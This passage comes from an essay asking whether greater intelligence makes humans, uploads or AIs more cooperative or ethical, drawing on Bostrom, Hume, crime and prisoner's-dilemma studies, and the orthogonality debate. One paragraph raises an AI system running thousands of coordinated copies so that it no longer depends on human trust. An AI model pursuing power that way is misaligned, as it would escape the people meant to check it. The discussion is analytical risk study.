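Copying also removes much of what protects the majority among humans. Amish children can grow up to disagree with their parents, but a copy starts with exactly the preferences that led the original to copy itself. Copies might later change their minds, but they would have little time to do so before making more copies. Society also wouldn't have generations to come up with new reasons for small families.

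The supply of computers and electricity would limit the growth, and Hanson worked out what might follow economically in a 1994 essay that Bostrom cites. As long as an upload can earn more than it costs to run, someone has a reason to make another copy, and each additional worker pushes wages down until they barely cover the cost of running a copy. This can happen even if most people find copying themselves repugnant, because the few who don't can supply most of the workers by copying themselves. Bostrom notes that a government promising every upload a minimum income while allowing unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt.

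Bostrom worries even more about what competition would select for. Uploads that worked all the time would outcompete those that spent time on friendship, music or jokes. Some might replace parts of their minds with specialized modules they bought, much as firms outsource their accounts, until nothing conscious was left. The result could be a very rich and technically brilliant civilization with nobody to enjoy it. Greater intelligence does not prevent this, since the most efficient workers may be extremely intelligent. Bostrom doesn't claim that this will happen, only that we have no good reason to assume evolution will keep producing things we value.

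### A single authority and its critics

Error-checking alone may not prevent such competitors from appearing. Bostrom thinks it could eliminate random mutations in uploads, but the uploads would still change as they learned and modified themselves. And some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to do it, so the trait doesn't need to arise by mutation.

Bostrom's remedy is to change which traits succeed. A government could tax outsourced minds and subsidize those with the qualities we value, or ban the most dangerous types. But a country that did this alone would become less productive than its rivals and eventually be overtaken, because selection would then act on countries instead of individuals. Bostrom concludes that if evolution is heading toward a terrible outcome, only a "singleton", a world order with a single highest decision-making power, could prevent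 it. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or even a self-enforcing moral code that everyone shared.

The last of these is closest to what the optimists hope for, but even if almost everyone were persuaded, it would still require a way to stop the rest.

Bostrom admits that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Hanson objects even to a well-meaning one. In *To Beat Aliens, We Must Become Aliens*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that each age of history has had values that the previous one would have disliked, and that a world government could let one age prevent all later ones. He asks whether egalitarian, leisurely foragers should have stopped the rise of farming, which brought hard work, war and slavery. The objection is reasonable against a government that froze everyone's way of life, but less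 persuasive against one that stepped in only to keep conscious beings from disappearing, since their disappearance would leave no later people to benefit.

Anything so drastic may also be unnecessary. If property rights held, people who refused to copy themselves could keep what they owned and live well as a shrinking fraction of the population. Bostrom replies that much more powerful competitors might steal from them or change the laws, and would in any case claim the unowned resources of space first. His reply is strong if nothing limits copying. But copies need computers, and a large data center is hard to hide, so a treaty among the few countries able to build them might slow the process without a world government. Like the limits on warheads, the treaty would depend on inspection, and it would become harder to enforce as computers got cheaper.

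A singleton would replace the danger of self-replication with the danger of concentrated power. Anyone who accepted Bostrom's argument would have an unselfish reason to want control of the world, and so would their rivals.

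## Intelligence, crime and cooperation in tests of living people

Psychologists and economists have compared the intelligence test scores and conduct of hundreds of thousands of ordinary people, whereas only a small number of experts debated the hydrogen bomb and mirror bacteria, and nobody has yet copied a mind. People who score higher commit fewer crimes and are better at sustaining cooperation with a partner they expect to meet again. But they are about as manipulative as everyone else, and they may cooperate less with a stranger they will never meet again.

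### Crime

*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, a 2015 study by Joseph Schwartz and colleagues, covered 21,513 Finnish men born in 1987. The Finnish military tests conscripts on verbal, mathematical and spatial reasoning and scores them from 1 to 9. The researchers compared these scores with official records of offenses between the ages of 15 and 21. Thompson (2015), in *Dull minds and criminal acts*, quotes their main result that men scoring 1 to 3 were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as men scoring 7 to 9.

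Offending fell fairly steadily as scores rose, for every type of reasoning and crime studied, except at the two ends of the scale. Men with the lowest score often offended slightly less than those just above them, and Stewart-Williams notes in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* that the decline seemed to level off or even slightly reverse at the top. The reversal is too small to suggest a distinct group of highly intelligent criminals. But the top score on a standard nine-point scale covers the highest 4 percent of people, those with an IQ above about 126, so the study cannot distinguish a good engineering student from an Enrico Fermi.

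The records also stop at 21, before most people have had a chance to embezzle from a company or take bribes, so they are much better evidence about assault and theft than about the abuse of power. And they leave out some of the most dangerous things that able people do, such as designing hydrogen bombs, because these are legal.

Stewart-Williams accepts that clever offenders are probably harder to catch, but doubts that this explains the whole pattern. If high and low scorers behaved the same way, a ratio of 3.6 would mean that high-scoring offenders faced less than 30 percent of the low scorers' risk of conviction. Studies based on self-reported offenses rather than convictions also find more offending among people with lower scores.

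It is harder to tell whether intelligence itself reduces crime. A third factor, such as a troubled home, might both lower a boy's test score and make him more likely to break the law. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) examined this in 700,514 Swedish men by comparing brothers, who share much of their upbringing. Across all the men, the study's statistical index of the risk of a violent conviction was 0.19 lower for each additional point on the nine-point scale. Between full brothers, it was only 0.10 lower per point.

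In the sample of full brothers, 6.6 percent had a violent conviction. Starting from that average, a man who scores one point higher would have a risk of about 4.5 percent by the first figure and about 5.4 percent by the second. Errors in the test make differences between brothers look smaller than they are, but Frisell and colleagues calculate that such errors would have brought the figure only to between −0.14 and −0.17. So something else that brothers share must explain part of the link.

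The evidence is against family income as the explanation. Adjusting for childhood income and other social conditions barely changed the Swedish result. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, a study of more than 650,000 Finns, first found 23 percent fewer arrests for violent crime for each additional $15,000 of family income. When the researchers compared siblings who had grown up at different levels of income, the difference disappeared.

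Genes are a more likely explanation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sons’ Intelligence Linked to Fathers’ Criminal History* describes a study of more than a million Swedish men in which the sons of men with criminal records tended to score lower on intelligence tests. The researchers attributed this to genes that fathers and sons share rather than to anything the fathers did. Full brothers share only about half the genes that vary between people, so even the figure of −0.10 may partly reflect genes that affect both intelligence and crime. If so, raising intelligence by other means would reduce crime less than these comparisons suggest.

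Stewart-Williams gives three reasons why able people might commit fewer crimes: they have more self-control, anticipate consequences better, and have better opportunities. The first two are forms of restraint, but the third is not, because a well-paid lawyer gives nothing up by not robbing shops. If the third reason is right, able people would behave worse whenever doing harm became their best opportunity.

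### Keeping up cooperation

*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) tested whether groups of more intelligent people are better at cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, the situation the United States and the Soviet Union faced over the hydrogen bomb.

They recruited students at the University of Warwick and gave them a test of abstract reasoning. Two days later the students came back to play for money, in sessions that separated the higher scorers from the lower scorers without telling them why. Each student played repeatedly with one anonymous partner. After every round there was a 75 percent chance of another, and when a game ended the student started again with someone new. The payoffs have standard names, and the researchers used these amounts:

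| Payoff | What happens | Points for the player |
|---|---|---|
| *T* (temptation) | The player cheats and the partner cooperates | 50 |
| *R* (reward) | Both cooperate | 48 |
| *P* (punishment) | Both cheat | 25 |
| *S* (sucker's payoff) | The player cooperates and the partner cheats | 12 |

The two groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Over the session, the rate rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the higher-scoring group but stayed at about 40 percent in the lower-scoring one.

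As in the repeated game between the two superpowers, cooperation can be stable only if there is a high enough chance of another round. If *δ* is that chance, and one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, cooperating is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) points in total and cheating is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good when

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With the study's payoffs this is (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 0.08, compared with one half for the superpowers' payoffs. At a 75 percent chance of another round, a player can expect three more rounds on average. Cheating a cooperative partner therefore gains 2 points now and loses 23 points in each later round, or about 69 in all.

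Much of the gap between the groups came from players who made this bad trade. Lower-scoring students more often cheated right after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to a known failure in much simpler tasks, where people can state a rule correctly but forget to apply it. Higher scorers were, if anything, more reliable at punishing partners who cheated.

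The researchers then lowered the chance of another round to 50 percent. That is still far above 0.08, but cooperation was low in both groups, except in one higher-scoring session, where it rose. Meeting the condition means that cooperation can last between two players who already trust each other, but they may never come to trust each other. The condition also leaves out *S*, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a new partner.

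A student who opens by cooperating gets 12 points instead of 25 in the first round if the partner is a cheat, a loss of 13. If the partner is a cooperator, the student ends up with 67 points more than by cheating in the longer game, where the chance of another round is 75 percent, but only 21 more in the shorter game, where it is 50 percent. Cooperating is therefore worth the risk if at least 16 percent of partners are cooperators in the longer game, and at least 38 percent in the shorter one. A few bad experiences could easily persuade a sensible player to stop cooperating in the shorter game.

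Other experiments support the main result. *Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025), a close replication of another paper by the same three researchers, confirmed that intelligence did not predict whether people cooperated in the first round, but that more intelligent players were more likely to match their partners' cooperation and made fewer errors. In a ten-round game, Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel found that a pair's average intelligence test score helped predict whether both would cooperate.

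The economist Garett Jones had found a similar pattern in 2008 when he compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at many American universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, the main American admissions test. Universities with high scores also tend to have richer students and different customs, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that sorts students within one university.

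When Proto and colleagues put students of all scores together, cooperation rose among both the higher and lower scorers, and their earnings converged. Students in the lower-scoring sessions earned about 3.5 points less per round than those in mixed sessions, while the higher scorers did not benefit significantly from being separated. The higher scorers seem to have taught the others to cooperate instead of exploiting them. This supports the hope that a minority of more intelligent people could improve everyone's conduct, at least when everyone profits from it.

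It may matter that the students did not know who was cleverer. In Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues' *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, telling players each other's intelligence scores reduced cooperation, because the higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In another game, the players had to agree on one of two outcomes, each somewhat better for a different player, and the higher scorers tried to force the one they preferred. If a treatment raised someone's intelligence, that person and everyone else would presumably know.

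### Kinder, or better at seeing their interest?

The higher and lower scorers at Warwick gave similar answers when asked afterward whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. A game with only one round is a better test of whether intelligence makes people kinder, because self-interest then favors cheating and no partner can retaliate. If intelligence does make people kinder, higher scorers should cooperate more even in that game.

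Kanazawa and Fontaine's *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma Game* reported that 53 percent of students in the lower-scoring half on intelligence cooperated, compared with 37 percent in the higher-scoring half. There were only 68 students, and a gap that large between the halves would arise by chance about one time in five. The link between intelligence and defection was statistically significant when the researchers used each student's exact score. Nearly all of the students, including most of the lower-scoring half, had above-average intelligence.

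An experiment with 162 students at a Spanish university supports the same conclusion. Those who were better at abstract reasoning cooperated less in the first of a series of one-round games with changing partners. When the students then played ten rounds with one partner, the better reasoners no longer cooperated less than the others. They had noticed that the situation was different and adapted, as one would expect of people who are good at finding means to their goals.

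But self-interest doesn't fully explain why more intelligent people cooperate. Proto and colleagues describe a one-round experiment by Stephen Burks and others in which one player decides how much money to transfer and the other then responds. More intelligent people transferred more when they went first. When they went second, they gave more to partners who had been generous and less to those who had not. The larger first transfers may only reflect a greater willingness to take risks, as Kanazawa and Fontaine point out. But rewarding a generous stranger costs money and brings nothing back, so it seems to reflect a sense of fairness.

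*An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) used Swedish records on 1.2 million people to study behavior outside the laboratory. According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), people who scored one standard deviation higher in intelligence (15 IQ points) were 40 percent more likely to give to charity, 31 percent more likely to vote and 14 percent more likely to own an environmentally friendly car. The associations also held between twins, so family background cannot fully explain them.

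PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* reports that education, but not adult income, accounted for part of the link between intelligence and these behaviors. It also reports that higher scorers described themselves as more altruistic, though people may flatter themselves in surveys. Giving to charity is better evidence of concern for others than cooperating in a repeated game. But giving up a profitable technology or a position of power could be a much greater sacrifice than making a modest donation or spending an hour at a polling station.

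The experiments suggest that intelligence increases cooperation most when the same people deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating, as in trade and ordinary diplomacy. Releasing a self-replicating organism is closer to a game with one round, because there may be no later chance to punish whoever released it. In such cases it would be unwise to count on intelligent people to cooperate as they do in repeated games.

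### Manipulative people

Psychologists group three traits as the "dark triad". Machiavellianism is a cold willingness to manipulate others, narcissism is a sense of superiority and a wish to dominate, and psychopathy combines a lack of remorse with antisocial and often impulsive behavior. People with these traits seem especially likely to seek power and misuse it. If intelligence generally made people more restrained, these traits should be less common among intelligent people.

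O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, combined 48 samples totaling 10,313 people. They compared two theories: that intelligent people are more exploitative because they can get away with it, and that less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they can't succeed in more respectable ways. The results gave little support to either theory, since the average correlations between intelligence and the Dark Triad traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) were between −0.05 and 0.03.

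Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, reached much the same conclusion from 143 studies. According to Clearer Thinking, which runs its own psychological studies, his correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.08. Even the largest accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in a trait. Michels did find a small negative correlation between intelligence and the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy, which fits the evidence on crime. More intelligent people seem to do less reckless harm, but not less calculated harm.

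Results vary widely between studies. Clearer Thinking found stronger links in its own research than the averages in either meta-analysis and could not explain the difference. PsyPost's *Evil geniuses* describes preliminary evidence linking better reasoning to Machiavellianism. Many of the studies also rely on questionnaires, which skilled manipulators may answer dishonestly, and this could hide a positive link between intelligence and manipulation.

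A correlation near zero means that some highly intelligent people will also be dangerously manipulative. Suppose 1 percent of people are dangerously manipulative and the trait is unrelated to intelligence. In a country of 100 million adults, 10,000 people will then be both dangerously manipulative and in the top 1 percent for intelligence. If everyone became more intelligent, there would still be one million manipulative people, but they would all be better at manipulating others. Their potential victims would also be harder to fool, so the total harm might rise or fall. But for a technology that a single determined person could misuse, the increased skill of a few dangerous people would probably matter more than everyone else's increased caution.

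### Reasoning in one's own favor

Intelligence might also help people argue themselves out of seeing a danger, as tsvibt concedes. In research published in 1991, the psychologist David Perkins and colleagues asked people to list arguments about disputed public issues. Those with higher IQs listed more arguments for their own side, but no more for the other side.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this and first circulated it in 2013. They showed 1,111 Americans the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 percent of the users improved, compared with 84 percent of the others, although the large number 223 makes the cream look effective. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice that the users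 did worse.

Other participants saw the same four numbers labeled as data on whether crime fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. In this version, numerate participants did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. The most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed most about what the data showed. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people check the arithmetic when they dislike their first impression and accept it without checking when they like it.

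Later studies cast doubt on this. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with a preregistered plan and did not find that more numerate people were more biased. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no such association in a large American sample in 2023. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak had already concluded in a 2013 review that the tendency to favor one's own side has little to do with intelligence.

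These findings give only weak support to the fear that clever people are especially prone to deceive themselves. They also undermine the hope that intelligence protects against self-deception, because the more able participants were still biased, though not clearly more than the others. None of the experiments asked people to judge a project they had spent years on, as Andrei Sakharov had on the Soviet bomb, and the temptation to reason badly is presumably much stronger in such cases. The scientists trying to build mirror cells changed their minds after specialists with no stake in the project went through the risks with them, and a cleverer team working alone might have needed that help just as much.

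## Whether greed, love and ambition persist in exceptionally able people

Even someone who reasoned without bias would need a goal. Critics of the hopeful view argue that intelligence only helps people find ways to get what they already want. If they are right, a cleverer species would pursue money, status and the good of its own children more effectively, and would have no reason to stop wanting them.

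### Reason and the passions

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic version of this argument in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume held that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay his debt and go to market. We can learn by reasoning that one thing causes another, but if we are indifferent to both, the knowledge has no effect on us. Hume argued that since reason cannot start an action, it cannot stop one either, and that only another desire can. He therefore wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

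Hume accepted that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness. On this view, perfect reasoning is compatible with both extreme selfishness and extreme self-sacrifice, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

But Hume's view is more compatible with the optimists' position than the famous line suggests. He thought a desire could be called unreasonable if it rested on a false belief or led someone to choose means that would not work. A man who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops wanting it when he learns that it isn't. tsvibt's argument about AI researchers relies on little more than this. It doesn't work on people whose desires aren't based on a mistake, such as someone who wants a weapon in order to use it.

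Hume also distinguished violent passions from calm ones, such as benevolence, the love of life and "kindness to children". The calm ones cause so little agitation that people mistake them for reason. In his view, when foresight seems to hold someone back, a calm desire is overruling a violent one. Hume called this strength of mind and thought that nobody has it all the time, since people often knowingly act against their own interest. If he was right, greater intelligence will produce much more restraint only if it also strengthens the calm desires or corrects a mistaken belief.

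### What evolution left in place

Around 2000, the psychologist Steven Pinker predicted in *Life in the Fourth Millennium* that people in the year 3000 would have much the same emotions as we do, including love, guilt, pride and lust. He wrote that evolution "is not a force that pushes us to greater intelligence and wisdom". It favors whatever reproduces fastest, and our biology will not change radically unless people with a particular trait have more babies worldwide for thousands of generations. Pinker expects our descendants to lie awake over quarrels with the people they care about most, and to crowd their spaceports at Thanksgiving if they have any.

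Selection might change the strength of a single desire faster than that, as in the argument about family size, but in that case it would make people want children more.

The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, argues that our ancestry also limits how good we can become. He calls humans "morally bounded" and traces much of our worst behavior to inherited preferences for our kin, our own group and mating. On kin, he says that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed, and compares this to male langur monkeys killing the infants of the male they have displaced. He doubts that education can remove such tendencies. He also does not think that concern for others comes from intelligence alone, since "there are a lot of intelligent evil people out there". He proposes building machines with only our better qualities and then letting humanity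 die out.

Dietrich's evidence shows that people have a capacity for cruelty, but it shows little about how often they must act on it. The great majority of stepfathers never harm a child. Murder rates differ more than tenfold between countries whose people share nearly all of their evolutionary history, so law and custom must matter a great deal. Dietrich accepts that whole societies came to see slavery as wrong. There may well be a moral limit, but he gives no way to tell how close we are to it.

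### The mathematically precocious at fifty

If intelligence weakened ordinary motives, the effect should be easiest to see in people of extreme ability. The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971. He and his successors found their subjects by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, which American students normally take at about 17.

Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later*, surveyed 1,650 people who had scored in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning in the 1970s and were now about 50. In 2017 and 2018 the study surveyed 334 even more exceptional people at about the same age. They had scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 in verbal reasoning before they were 13, which put them in the top 1 in 10,000. This is about as rare as an IQ of 156, far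 above the highest level that the Finnish crime study distinguished. Around 70 percent of those eligible took part in each survey.

The researchers asked people to say in their own words what made life worth living. In the top 1-in-10,000 group, 68 percent of the men and 75 percent of the women mentioned family, while 18 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women mentioned work. In the oldest group, who were in the top 1 in 100, 60 percent of the men and 69 percent of the women mentioned family. Attachment to family was therefore at least as common in the abler group.

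Ambition persisted too. On average, the men put more weight than the women on a high income, taking risks and being the best in their field. The men also agreed more strongly that society should invest in them because their ideas were better than most people's. The women cared more about community and close relationships, and felt more strongly that nobody should go without life's necessities. Similar differences appear in the general population. But in the top 1-in-10,000 group, a quarter of the women and just under a tenth of the men said they would be unwilling to work 40 hours a week even in their ideal job.

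About 70 percent of the people in the later survey donated the $20 they had earned by taking part to a scholarship fund for gifted children from poor families. That was generous, but it cost them little, since the median income in the top 1-in-10,000 group was $170,000 for men and $101,000 for women. The fund also helps children who are much like they once were.

The study may understate the desire for money and power, because few people would tell a researcher that they live for either. People of average ability were not asked the same questions, so the study can't show whether its participants love their families more or less than others do. But it is good evidence that even people with extraordinary mathematical talent still have ordinary attachments and ambitions.

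### Personality across the whole range

A much larger body of research compares people of all abilities. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, combined earlier results on how cognitive ability is related to dozens of personality traits. According to *Our Methodology*, a chapter of the same work, the data came from 1,325 studies in more than 50 countries. These are some of the correlations with general mental ability, corrected for errors of measurement:

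| Trait | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Openness to ideas and experience | 0.26 |
| Dominance | 0.10 |
| Ambition | 0.06 |
| Striving for achievement | 0.04 |
| Risk taking | 0.03 |
| Self-control | 0.01 |
| Agreeableness | −0.01 |
| Modesty | −0.13 |

Those correlations are slightly positive, whereas they would be clearly negative if intelligence rid people of ambition or the wish to dominate. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, so a correlation of 0.06 puts that person's expected ambition 0.12 standard deviations above average, at about the 55th percentile. For dominance it would be about the 58th. These are averages, and Stanek and Ones estimate that the correlation with ambition ranges from about −0.16 to 0.29 across most settings.

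The figure for self-control weakens the optimists' case, because self-control is the nearest thing in the table to Hume's strength of mind. Stewart-Williams also suggested it as one reason why able people commit fewer crimes. However, much of this research relies on self-reports. A clever person with clever friends may judge their own self-control by a high standard, which would hide a real difference.

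Intelligence has a correlation of −0.01 with agreeableness, a broad trait that includes compassion. That result covers about 330,000 people and does not depend on Project Talent, a 1960 survey of American high school students, so it is a better guide than the results for compassion alone. The full data show a correlation of 0.26 between intelligence and compassion, which would be the best evidence for the optimists, but about 99 percent of the people behind that figure came from Project Talent. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, Stanek and Ones repeat the calculation without that survey, and the correlation falls to −0.01. Neither figure for compassion is very reliable, because the first depends on one survey of teenagers and the second on only 3,021 people.

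Of the five main personality traits, only openness and emotional stability have shown consistent links with giftedness, according to *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?*, which compares members of the high-IQ society Mensa with the general population. Stanek and Ones find a stronger correlation, 0.40, for the part of openness that concerns interest in ideas. So curiosity is the motive that most clearly grows with intelligence. It may help people notice that they are wrong, but it also makes dangerous research attractive, as it did for many of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos.

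### Intelligence and the holding of power

Ambitious people can do much more harm if they get power, but the most intelligent people often don't get it. Patel suggests that extreme power may be even less closely related to skill with abstract concepts than to height. He gives no data for this, but his explanation is plausible: power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and his legal powers don't depend on his skill with abstract concepts.

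The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth offers a partial test, because it recorded what jobs people held at about 50. Combining the men and women in each group gives these results:

| | Top 1 in 100 (1,159 people) | Top 1 in 200 (491 people) | Top 1 in 10,000 (334 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured at a major research university | 3.4% | 5.1% | 10.8% |
| Top executive at a Fortune 500 company | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
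| Senior government position | 2.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Academic success rises steeply with ability, even among exceptionally able people. So does success in large companies, which counts somewhat against Patel's view, since running a large company is a kind of power. Success in government shows no sign of rising with ability, though the apparent decline may be chance because the last figure represents only four people. Most of these officials would have been senior civil servants rather than political leaders, so the table provides little evidence about who becomes president.

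Rulers can also use other people's intelligence. Truman did not need to understand the physics of the hydrogen bomb to order one. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Trevithick gained no power from his invention, but having many people like him helped Britain set up a global empire. If everyone became more intelligent, governments might be able to do far more, even if the same sort of people governed and wanted the same things.

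One reader answered Patel that a single AI system might combine a great physicist's understanding of science with a successful politician's understanding of people, and that thousands of copies of it could cooperate toward the same goals. The system would then depend much less on the trust of others, and needing that trust is one of the main limits on ambitious people now.

### The same motives, different behavior

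Behavior may change even if motives persist. Pinker observes that slavery, despotism and blood feuds have vanished from vast parts of the world, although he says human nature stayed the same. He also admits that people were wrong when they called war, racial segregation and the political inequality of women inevitable. He thinks the rule of law came about partly because people recognized the limits of human wisdom and goodness. A society can therefore become more restrained without its members becoming less selfish.

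Love of children can have very different effects. It can lead a couple to have eight children, or to have one or two and spend heavily on their education, as many parents do in countries where birth rates have fallen. It can also make people worry about the world their distant descendants will live in. The precocious men and women both said that family mattered more to them than work, but in the top 1-in-10,000 group, women spent about 41 hours a week on family and household, compared with 34 for men, and men spent more time than women on their careers.

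Even if our descendants love their children, we cannot infer from this whether they will build self-replicating probes, since that love could be a reason to launch the probes or to refuse.

Foresight can also restrain greed without reducing it. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume argues that no other passion is strong enough to control the love of gain, but that the love of gain can control itself by changing direction. With a little reflection, people see that they will acquire more by respecting one another's property than by grabbing what they can, which would destroy the society that makes them rich. The higher-scoring students at Warwick seem to have reasoned similarly when they gave up a 2-point gain to keep a partner's cooperation.

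This kind of restraint is the optimists' best reply to the claim that greed will persist, because even greedy people will hold back when doing so serves their interests. But someone powerful enough to take what they want without fear of retaliation has no selfish reason to hold back, and greater intelligence would help them recognize when they had that much power.

### Editing one's own motives

People may not always have to keep the motives they inherited. Pinker thought it far from certain that we would redesign human nature through genetic engineering, since people repulsed by genetically modified soybeans are unlikely to welcome modified babies. That taboo may last for decades, but it is less likely to last a thousand years. People with a drinking problem can already alter a desire, though crudely, by taking drugs that reduce their craving for alcohol.

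In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala argues that people who can edit their desires may gradually stop being recognizably human. He compares this to an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because it no longer had to do anything except replicate, and shorter strands replicated faster.

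Sotala thinks something similar could happen to human motives. A person might begin with a small change to feel a little happier, then find the next change less alarming, and end up permanently blissful and uninterested in anything else. Like Bostrom, he fears that people who gave up traits that no longer helped them compete would displace those who kept them.

Suppose each edit weakens someone's concern for other people by 5 percent, and the person considers a loss that small acceptable. After 20 edits, 36 percent of the original concern remains (0.95²⁰), and after 50 edits only 8 percent. The person might have been horrified by this result at the start, but has already lost most of that concern by the time they approve the fiftieth edit. Greater intelligence would make the drift easier to foresee, but would prevent it only if the person still cared enough to stop.

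The motives people have now would guide at least the first edits. On Hume's account they would have to, because only a desire can lead someone to change a desire. A mother who loves her son has a strong reason to refuse an edit that would end that love, since he would suffer for it. Bostrom argues more generally that almost any agent has a reason to preserve its present final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still wants them later. So if people could edit their motives, love might be more likely to survive than jealousy, because many people wish they were less jealous and few wish they loved their children less.

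That gives the optimists some hope. People who wanted more strength of mind could edit themselves to strengthen their calm desires and weaken their violent ones. But Hume's calm desires include resentment as well as benevolence, and a lifelong wish to rule can also be calm. A would-be dictator could use the same technique to get rid of guilt, fear and impatience. If people edit themselves in whatever direction they already prefer, the average person might become kinder while the most dangerous people became more ruthless.

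Sotala doubts that even a world authority could control the competition that would follow, and expects humanity eventually to vanish. The RNA experiment only weakly supports such a confident prediction, because Spiegelman's molecules gained nothing by cooperating, whereas people depend on others who can reward kindness and punish cheating. One reader also pointed out to Sotala that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction. Much would depend on what society rewarded. Traders or soldiers whose rivals had removed their compassion might feel forced to do the same, even if they would all have preferred to keep it.

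## The dispute over whether more intelligent agents are more ethical

The economist Scott Sumner thinks agents have mostly become more ethical as they have become more intelligent, and he is cautiously optimistic that this will continue once AIs are smarter than people. He argued the point with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at LessOnline, a 2025 bloggers' conference in Berkeley. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), by the blogger Peter McCluskey, describes Sumner's view. However, if people could edit their own motives, some might make themselves both more capable and crueler.

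The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentions in *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now* that he discussed the orthogonality thesis with Soares at the same conference. In an earlier essay, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he had rejected any form of the thesis that matters in practice, partly because so few great scientists supported Hitler.

### Sumner's trend

Much of the trend is real. Most countries have abolished slavery and judicial torture, and murder is far rarer in Europe than it was in the Middle Ages. Average intelligence test scores also rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. But the same countries became richer, better educated and better policed, and any of these changes could have improved people's conduct. Britain and the United States abolished slavery before intelligence tests existed, so nobody knows whether people had become more intelligent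 by then.

McCluskey thinks there is a similar pattern in the animal kingdom, and cites single cells that came to cooperate as multicellular organisms. This example fits Sumner's argument poorly, because the cells needed no intelligence to cooperate. Many of the resulting animals also survive by eating other animals.

Germany is the obvious counterexample. Its scientists had won more Nobel Prizes than those of any other country by the time the Nazis took power in 1933. Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025), a podcast Sumner recorded at the conference, includes a discussion of the Nazis as a historical outlier. They probably were, but a trend with rare outliers is reassuring only if the outliers can't do too much damage.

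Sumner has also suggested that an AI might have better ethics if it did not share its makers' values. For instance, an AI built by Nazis would treat Jews better if it had not absorbed Nazi values. McCluskey thinks this is partly right, but that it probably depends on the Nazi moral system containing contradictions that a better reasoner could find.

### Scientists under Hitler

Aaronson describes the Nazis with prestigious professorships as "mostly mediocrities, second-raters full of resentment" toward colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. He calls the Second World War a civilization-scale test of the orthogonality thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted the more thoughtful people.

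Heisenberg is a doubtful example of a Nazi. He never joined the party, and in 1937 an SS newspaper attacked him as a "white Jew" for teaching Einstein's physics. But he turned down chances to emigrate, and he helped lead German research on nuclear reactors during the war. He seems to have been a patriot willing to serve a regime he disliked.

Jordan, who helped Heisenberg and Max Born create quantum mechanics, joined both the Nazi Party and its stormtroopers. Aaronson does not mention several other exceptions. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, publicly praised Hitler as early as 1924. Oswald Teichmüller, whose mathematics is still important, organized a student boycott of a Jewish professor's lectures. Wernher von Braun was an SS officer, and thousands of concentration camp prisoners died building his rockets. Lenard and Stark were resentful, but none of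 these men was second-rate.

Still, most of the greatest scientists of the time opposed Hitler. Dung, who discusses Aaronson's argument, notes that most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria. But many of them had no choice, and they did not need unusual moral insight to reject a movement that wanted to destroy them. A law of April 1933 removed Jews from the civil service, which included the universities. Born lost his post at Göttingen, and Hans Bethe lost his at Tübingen because his mother came from a Jewish family.

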